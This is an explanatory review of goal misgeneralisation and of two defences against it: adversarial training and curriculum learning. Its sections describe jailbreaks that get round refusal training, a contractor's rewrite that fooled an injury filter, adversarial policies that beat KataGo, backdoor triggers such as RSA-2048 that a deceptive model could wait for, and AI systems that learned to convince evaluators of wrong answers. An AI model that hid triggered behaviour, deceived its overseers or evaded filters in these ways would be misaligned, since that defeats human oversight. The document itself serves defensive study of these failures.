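# Adversarial Training and Curriculum Learning as Defences Against Goal Misgeneralisation

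## What goal misgeneralisation is and why training reward permits it

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a machine-learning model trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation, such as navigating, planning or answering questions, but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Adversarial training and curriculum learning are two families of training methods intended to prevent this failure.

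In reinforcement learning, a model called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. The designers choose the reward to express an intended goal, but they can train the agent only on some mix of situations, and the mix it meets in deployment will usually differ, which is called a distribution shift. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some new situations. An agent that has learned a proxy goal may show no sign of it until the distribution shifts.

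### The first demonstrations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

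Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the trained agent without further training. It handled the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that such an agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it mostly ran into coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, but their figures for the standard agent are consistent with Shah and colleagues' independent replication.

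To test what the agent had learned to seek, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, which means the agent's policy and critic had learned different proxies. The agent's "goal" is therefore a description of its behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

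In CoinRun, the failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomisation reduced it further. Similarly, an agent that Shah and colleagues trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues built their environments to produce the failure, but in an example from DeepMind it arose unplanned. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as behaviour "that we didn't design". An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes and that it does not know at the start. It earns a reward for each correct next sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in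 the right order, sometimes dropping out partway, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. The training also included a side task of predicting the bot's position, but it never directly rewarded following the bot. Researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, incurring repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy of random moves, even though it could observe its own past reward.

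The failure also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. When given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the collection is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

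### Lost skills and wrong rewards

When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a loss of capability, which usually does little harm. An agent that stands still or moves at random gets a reward around zero, while one that follows the anti-expert gets a large negative reward.

Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. The first, A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), supposes that the agent is pursuing some goal R and averages over the possible goals. The second, D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), supposes that it is following some fixed rule d with no goal behind it. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and A(τ) is on average greater than D(τ). They tried the definition in a small grid world, on paths scripted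 to imitate each kind of failure. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be, and the sums become intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers infer the goal from what the agent does. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task.

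Specification gaming is a different fault, in which the model does what the reward favours but the reward itself is wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent rewarded for hitting intermediate targets on the way to a destination learns to circle the destination indefinitely, collecting reward without finishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how the model scores on the training reward while it misbehaves. The score is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralisation.

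Applying that test requires knowing what the training would have rewarded, which can be unclear with language models. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But the human raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, when a model receives an imperfect goal and then generalises badly from it.

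### Why the reward cannot decide

Training reward depends only on what a policy does in the training situations. Two policies that act alike in all of those situations get the same reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that rank her chosen flights highest. On the first occasion, Alice chose a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. The second occasion was similar. Her true weights are −1 for price, −5 for each stop and −3 for night, which give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3. These weights predict her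 choice equally well, even though they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. Both times, Alice chose the only non-stop flight on offer, so her choices give almost no evidence of her preferences about price or time of day, and more training on them would not help.

A single choice between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would separate the two sets of weights. It would be a distinguishing situation, meaning one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less of the intended reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea for game levels. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns less than V* − C under the intended goal, where V* is the best return achievable in that level under the intended goal. A level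 is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in a non-distinguishing level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

Even if the training mix includes some distinguishing situations, there may be too few to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one level in a thousand is distinguishing. A policy that gets zero return in those levels and the best possible return in all the others has an average return at most 0.001 below the optimum, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum can end on such a policy.

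When several policies fit the training reward about equally well, the learner's inductive bias (its built-in preference among them) and chance determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or provides more frequent successes to learn from. They trained one agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless to it.

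Newer evidence suggests that deep reinforcement learning does favour simpler policies. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese that lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and it went directly to the cheese only in a third phase. The researchers explain such stages as a trade-off between performance and complexity that shifts during training. If so, the simpler of two policies that perform equally well in training would have the advantage. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers an untested geometric conjecture that a simple goal constrains fewer of the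 network's parameters, so the networks that pursue it fill more of the space that training searches.

Chance can matter as much. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and found that their preferences were more arbitrary than a general preference for colour over shape. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Of 100 agents offered a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. Predicting the learned goal from the training set-up remains a research problem. *Understanding Goal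 Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it using over 100 training pipelines, testing the agents from each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Two defences and what they need

In adversarial training, a search process called the adversary looks for cases where the model does badly, and the model is then trained on them. An adversary that could move the coin in CoinRun would soon find that the agent fails when the coin lies off its path, and such levels would fill the training set until going right no longer earned the reward. This helps because the designers do not have to guess the proxy goal beforehand; the model's failures guide the search to it.

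A curriculum is a deliberate choice of which tasks a model trains on, and in what order or proportion. The 2% experiment made a small change to the proportion. Order may also matter if, as Elliott and colleagues observed, agents pass through simple policies on the way to complex ones. Domain randomisation, the standard alternative, samples environments at random from a fixed distribution, so situations that are rare in that distribution stay rare in training. Adversarial training and curriculum learning overlap, because an adversary that keeps picking new levels as the agent improves creates a curriculum.

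Both defences need training situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, a correct judgement of the model's behaviour in those situations, and a learner that learns what was intended from that judgement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the first two as assumptions of their method.

Distinguishing situations are easy to find when a simulator can generate any maze, but harder to find when the goals differ over something that nobody thought to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" lead to different bookings only once a pandemic begins. Adversarial training or a curriculum could reveal the difference only if the adversary could construct such a situation or the curriculum included one.

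In CoinRun, judging behaviour correctly took no extra work, because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it lies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in the very rare cases that matter. Sometimes no correct judgement is available. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers questions about facts its developers cannot observe. When the developers' ratings are right, the honest answers are also the ones they would rate as true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Their proof does not show that dishonesty is likely.

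An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training data contain enough information to identify the right one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for eating apples and lost it on colliding with monsters, against which it could pick up shields. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. It ate some apples and never earned reward for picking up a shield, so its rewards distinguished the two goals. In longer tests, however, it kept gathering shields after it had destroyed the monsters, at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this. More varied training was less effective in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who placed cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until that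 region was quite large, so the small amount of variation that was enough in the coin experiment is not enough in general. Deceptive alignment would be harder still to prevent, because a deceptive model behaves well in training knowing what its trainers want to see, and so earns the same reward there as the model they intended.

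## Training on inputs that make the model fail

In adversarial training, an adversary, which may be a person, another model or an automatic search, proposes inputs to the current model. A judge grades the model's behaviour on each one. The developers add the failures to the training data, together with the behaviour they wanted, and train the model further. They then repeat the process with the updated model, which may fail on different inputs.

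In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a typical version of adversarial training on language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. In each round, an automatic search altered ordinary examples to make the current model misclassify them, and 200 of these went into a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

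### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim of the loop as a single objective for image classifiers:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from the training distribution. θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The adversary may add to the image any change δ from an allowed set S, such as all changes that alter each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to make the average of these highest losses as small as possible.

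Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. The gradient measures how a small change in each pixel affects the loss. The search starts at a random point near the original image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label.

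If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed change can fool the model on those examples. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on the search coming close to the true maximum loss. To check the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, which suggests that gradient searches rarely miss a much higher loss, although the researchers acknowledged that isolated worse inputs could exist. Their best network for handwritten digits was over 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, but accuracy on small colour photographs was only 46%.

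For goal misgeneralisation, S would have to include distinguishing situations. Moving the coin to another part of a CoinRun level changes the image far more than an adversary limited to faint pixel changes could. Work on unintended goals therefore lets the adversary propose any input. This creates two difficulties that did not arise with the image classifiers. The adversary has to search a vast space, and the correct label for an old input no longer carries over to a new one, so someone or something has to judge the model's response.

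### Christiano's argument for targeting the worst case

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this unrestricted kind of adversarial training in essays from 2018 and 2019. A powerful system could do irreversible damage quickly, so good average performance is not enough if the system sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in ten million. A test on 100,000 random inputs would have about a 99% chance of finding no failures, and the failures would hardly affect the average reward. Yet a hundred million uses would produce about ten catastrophic failures, and a distribution shift could make the dangerous inputs much more common.

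Christiano distinguished two requirements, that a model earn a high reward on average and that it behave acceptably on every input. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) adopts this distinction. Ordinary training serves the first requirement. For the second, Christiano proposed training an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, then training the model on the inputs it finds. An overseer, ideally one much more capable than the model, would decide which outputs count as catastrophic.

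Christiano did not expect this to remove every error. In what he called a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it can't handle a novel situation. In a malign failure, it continues to act competently but towards an unintended goal, which is very close to what this report calls goal misgeneralisation. He thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but that malign ones might be avoidable. He acknowledged that the distinction is not always clear and that his hope of sharpening it was highly speculative.

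### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Christiano also proposed the first substantial test of the idea, which Redwood Research carried out. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, explained in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that Christiano divides the alignment problem into the difficulty of judging a system's actions and the difficulty of avoiding catastrophes. Ziegler's team worked on the second and chose a task whose outputs people could judge fairly easily.

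In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction, and it had to write one more without introducing an injury to any character. They trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to score each continuation for injury, so that a filter could discard the risky ones. They defined a catastrophe as an injurious continuation that the classifier let through.

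The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation. The researchers then attacked it in three ways, retraining after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and could submit one only if the classifier gave it a score below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased the handwritten examples. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples, about a fifth of them injurious.
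- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. They also set a strict filter that rejected any continuation scoring above about 0.2%. It discarded roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but human raters found the accepted ones almost as good as unfiltered text.

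Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. A fresh test set of 100,033 snippets contained 2,447 injurious ones. The baseline classifier missed two of them, the classifier trained on handwritten attacks missed three, and the final classifier missed two. These failure rates are around 0.1%, which left too few misses for the test to show much improvement.

New failures did become harder to find. With the rewriting tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). Snippets that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed. The remaining failures also seemed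 milder, but this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

Redwood Research soon assessed its project less favourably. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) called the tone of the team's original blog post "too positive" and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression of what the team had accomplished. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it fell well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures on random samples. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a team member produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

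A follow-up analysis cast doubt on how much the classifier had learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most were injurious. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to score text as riskier when it had telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the longer search times show that one style of attack became less effective, but they are little evidence about other inputs. The team did not conclude that adversarial training fails, because its own choices, such as using a small model and seldom retraining during the attacks, could explain the result.

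### New attacks on defended Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though the adversary loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The result is evidence against the idea that more capable systems become robust to attack without special effort, which AI safety researchers often assumed, according to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Go was a favourable test of that assumption because programs play far better than people and each turn allows only a limited set of moves.

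Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start some of the program's practice games against itself from hand-written positions based on the attack. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the updated program. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

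The defended programs did well against the attacks they had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary. But the researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended programs, with the results below. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and even 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

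| Defence | New adversary | Games won by the adversary | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | Cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | Cyclic attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of the loop | Last adversary from the loop | 42% | 65,536 |
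| Nine rounds of the loop | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of the loop | The same separately trained adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of these adversaries found another version of the cyclic attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find the variants equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one carried over poorly to the next. The only non-cyclic attack was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

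The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games once the nine-round program searched more deeply, and no cyclic attack on the hand-trained versions matched the original 97% win rate. But training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat. The convolutional design cannot be the sole cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes.

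The Go and Redwood studies measure reliability or skill more than goals. KataGo is still playing to win when it loses its ring of stones, so this is a benign failure in Christiano's terms. Many of the Redwood classifier's failures were benign too. They happened because the classifier didn't recognise that a sentence implied an injury, and the team points out that a model trying its best could make the same mistake.

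Inputs that make the model fail are also hard to find in goal misgeneralisation, and training on them may again produce too narrow a fix. It is less clear whether unintended goals are as hard to train away as gaps in skill. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal already has the abilities it needs, and in CoinRun a small share of levels with a moved coin was enough to change the model's behaviour. Redwood hoped that catastrophes requiring skill would also be easier to train away, since a model can avoid them by not carrying them out. To study such cases, it suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the story-writing model itself. A weak model would then almost never fail, because failing would require some knowledge of how to describe an injury.

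### Transfer to attacks outside the training set

Language model developers rarely know in advance which attacks their models will face. Most of the evidence on whether adversarial training protects against new attacks concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and similar attacks on classifiers.

Howe and colleagues tested whether training classifiers against one attack also protects them against others, using models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or parts of words) to add to the end of a text. This also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string differently. When the researchers inserted the GCG string nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small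 ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attack and defence require. On the spam task, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. This held at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so they think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

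Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an adversarially trained language model may refuse a request disguised by an optimised string but comply when the request is translated or put in the past tense. This resembles goal misgeneralisation more closely than the Go failures do, because the model understands the reworded request and answers it competently, but its learned refusals don't extend to the new wording.

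Hu and colleagues start their explanation from the min-max objective. Developers want a low worst-case loss averaged over all the prompts people might write, but they can only minimise it over a limited training set. Standard methods search for the worst small change to each training prompt, usually in the numerical representation of its words, but don't cover prompts outside the set. Hu and colleagues therefore used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to work backwards from harmful answers to prompts that might produce them. They generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and ran adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

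They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods and prove a bound on the remaining gap. Suppose the worst-case loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the distributions of generated and real prompts differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the average on real ones. The bound is only useful when ε is small, and developers cannot easily measure ε because they don't have the full distribution of real prompts. If the generator never produces some kind of distinguishing situation, that kind stays missing from the training prompts.

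*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much better transfer with a different kind of defence, which selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when trained on three families of attack. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave 98.32%, and training only on GCG attacks gave 97.18%. These are the developers' own figures. The defence also refused about 10% to 11% of requests in a test of excessive refusal. The rejection rates show that resistance to one family of attacks can extend to others, but the usual adversarial loop is a different method and may not achieve the same.

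### What breaks the loop

The loop cannot correct a failure that its adversary never finds. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 20th would take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years, but a deployed system might run into any of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise argues that the space of inputs may be too large for a search to detect all potential catastrophic behaviour. Some inputs, such as real evidence of an event that has not happened yet, may be impossible to produce before deployment.

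Errors by the judge can make the loop harmful. If the judge approves of behaviour that serves a proxy goal, the training data won't label that behaviour as a failure, and training may even reinforce it. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that their overseers could recognise a catastrophe in any new example, but their contractors sometimes disagreed about whether a snippet was injurious, particularly since many of the attacks were borderline. The danger is greater when a model is trained to maximise the judge's approval. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that exploiting the judge's weaknesses then becomes part of the training objective.

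Even with a good search and a correct judge, the model may learn a fix that covers only the cases the search found. Redwood proposed retraining after many small batches of attacks. Its contractors often reused simple tactics, and they would have had to try others once the model quickly learned to resist those. Eventually they would have had to write examples that looked just like ordinary text, leaving the classifier no signs to rely on. Tseng and colleagues also recommend training on more varied attacks, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them.

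## Adversarial training on internal states and predicted behaviour

An adversary that works by constructing inputs cannot produce every input that might trigger bad behaviour. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, but anyone who had them could check them with a single multiplication. A deceptive model could behave well until the primes appeared in its input. Repeated attack and retraining would never trigger the bad behaviour, because the adversary would first have to factorise the number. But somebody might publish the factors while the model is in use, and the model could then behave badly.

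The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to create. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger gives two more examples: an input that shows the year to be 2030, and an input that contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. An adversary can type a false date but can't supply everything else a real input from 2030 would contain, and nobody knows whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists.

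Even without such triggers, good behaviour in training is only modest evidence of good behaviour later. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n training inputs and then meets m deployment inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. If we initially consider every failure rate equally likely, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is m / (m + n + 1). After a million clean training inputs, the probability of at least one failure in the next million uses would be about one half. The calculation doesn't apply if deployment contains a trigger that training lacked.

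### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano's remedy, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. Training then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably in that situation.

The descriptions need some limits. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" describes a failure by definition, so no model could pass the test. Christiano therefore wanted to restrict the adversary to descriptions under which a model could fairly easily behave well, while keeping enough of them for the adversary to find a bad one if any existed. Hubinger replaced most of this restriction with a weighting by probability:

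penalty = P(α | deployment) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α, deployment)

Here α is the description the adversary has chosen. The first factor is the probability that a deployment input fits α, and the second is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably given such an input. Their product is the probability that both happen, so it cannot exceed the model's overall probability of unacceptable behaviour. The two are equal when α covers every input on which the model behaves unacceptably.

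The scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic can serve as an example, with invented figures. The adversary proposes the description "a pandemic has made restaurants dangerous". An overseer estimates that one request in 1,000 will fit it and that the assistant would still book a restaurant in 80% of those cases, so the penalty is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. The description "the friend has moved abroad" fits one request in 100, but the assistant would get only 2% of those wrong, so the penalty is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The adversary therefore chooses the pandemic description. If training then cuts the assistant's error rate on pandemic requests from 80% to 5%, the penalty for that description falls to 0.00005, and the description of the friend moving abroad becomes the better attack.

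The second factor is the hard one to estimate. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so they have to work out from the model's internals what it would do. For instance, they might find a part of the network that tests for the factors of RSA-2048 and a connection from it to the choice of action. Hubinger concludes that the scheme has little chance of working without tools that make models transparent in this way.

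Hubinger considers it most critical that training can find a model that performs competitively and is transparent enough for the overseer to verify. An overseer who can't see inside a model should remain uncertain about it, so a harmless but opaque model would still be penalised. The overseer also relies on help from the model, which might be untrustworthy. Hubinger suggests getting this help from an earlier version that the overseer already trusts, and checking often enough that a newer version has no time to become deceptive between checks.

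### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training is a version of this idea that researchers can run today without understanding the model. As a network processes an input, each layer produces activations, the numbers it passes to later layers, and the adversary changes these directly. A model that behaves differently when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 must somehow register internally whether they are present. An adversary might be able to change the activations that register this without knowing the factors.

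Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an output. The objective is then almost the same as for image classifiers:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss and y for the desired output. The only difference is that the adversary adds its change δ to the activations f(x) instead of to x. The size of δ must be limited to ε, because an adversary that could make unlimited changes close to the output could force any answer from any model, and training could not prevent it. Casper and colleagues also kept each altered activation within the range that occurred naturally in the same batch of data.

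This adversary is untargeted, meaning it pushes the model away from the desired output in whatever direction raises the loss most. A targeted adversary pushes the model towards a particular bad output ỹ, such as instructions for a crime. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which it uses as a baseline for another defence. The adversary takes 16 gradient steps to find changes to the activations, each with a norm below 6, at the model's input embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. These changes make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then updates the weights to have the opposite effect while the changes remain in place, and repeats this process for 500 steps.

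### Results on unfamiliar attacks and planted triggers

Casper and colleagues asked whether latent adversarial training protects against failures for which the trainers have no examples. They first planted trojans, or backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, in three kinds of model. They then trained each model further on clean data, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. Ordinary adversarial training altered pixels in the image model and the numerical embeddings of words in the text models.

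The image model was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with eight trojans. The researchers tested it on the trojans' triggers and on 18 kinds of attack absent from training. For each method, they measured the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy. Latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most models more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

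The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. On Redwood's injury data, latent training of a DeBERTa classifier beat ordinary adversarial training by about 1%, both for human-written attacks and for trojans. The third model, Llama-2-7B-chat, was first trained on a mixture of desirable text, undesirable text and eight trojans, then on desirable text alone. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with another, although the trojans were identical. Every method, including random changes, entrenched a trojan further under some settings. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on which layer the adversary attacks, and that they had no principled way to choose ε.

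A targeted adversary did better against language-model failures whose general nature the trainers knew. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-instruct to refuse harmful requests. They began with ordinary refusal training, then trained the model under attacks on its word embeddings and four of its layers. To preserve its other abilities, they penalised changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations.

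| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Success when another language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
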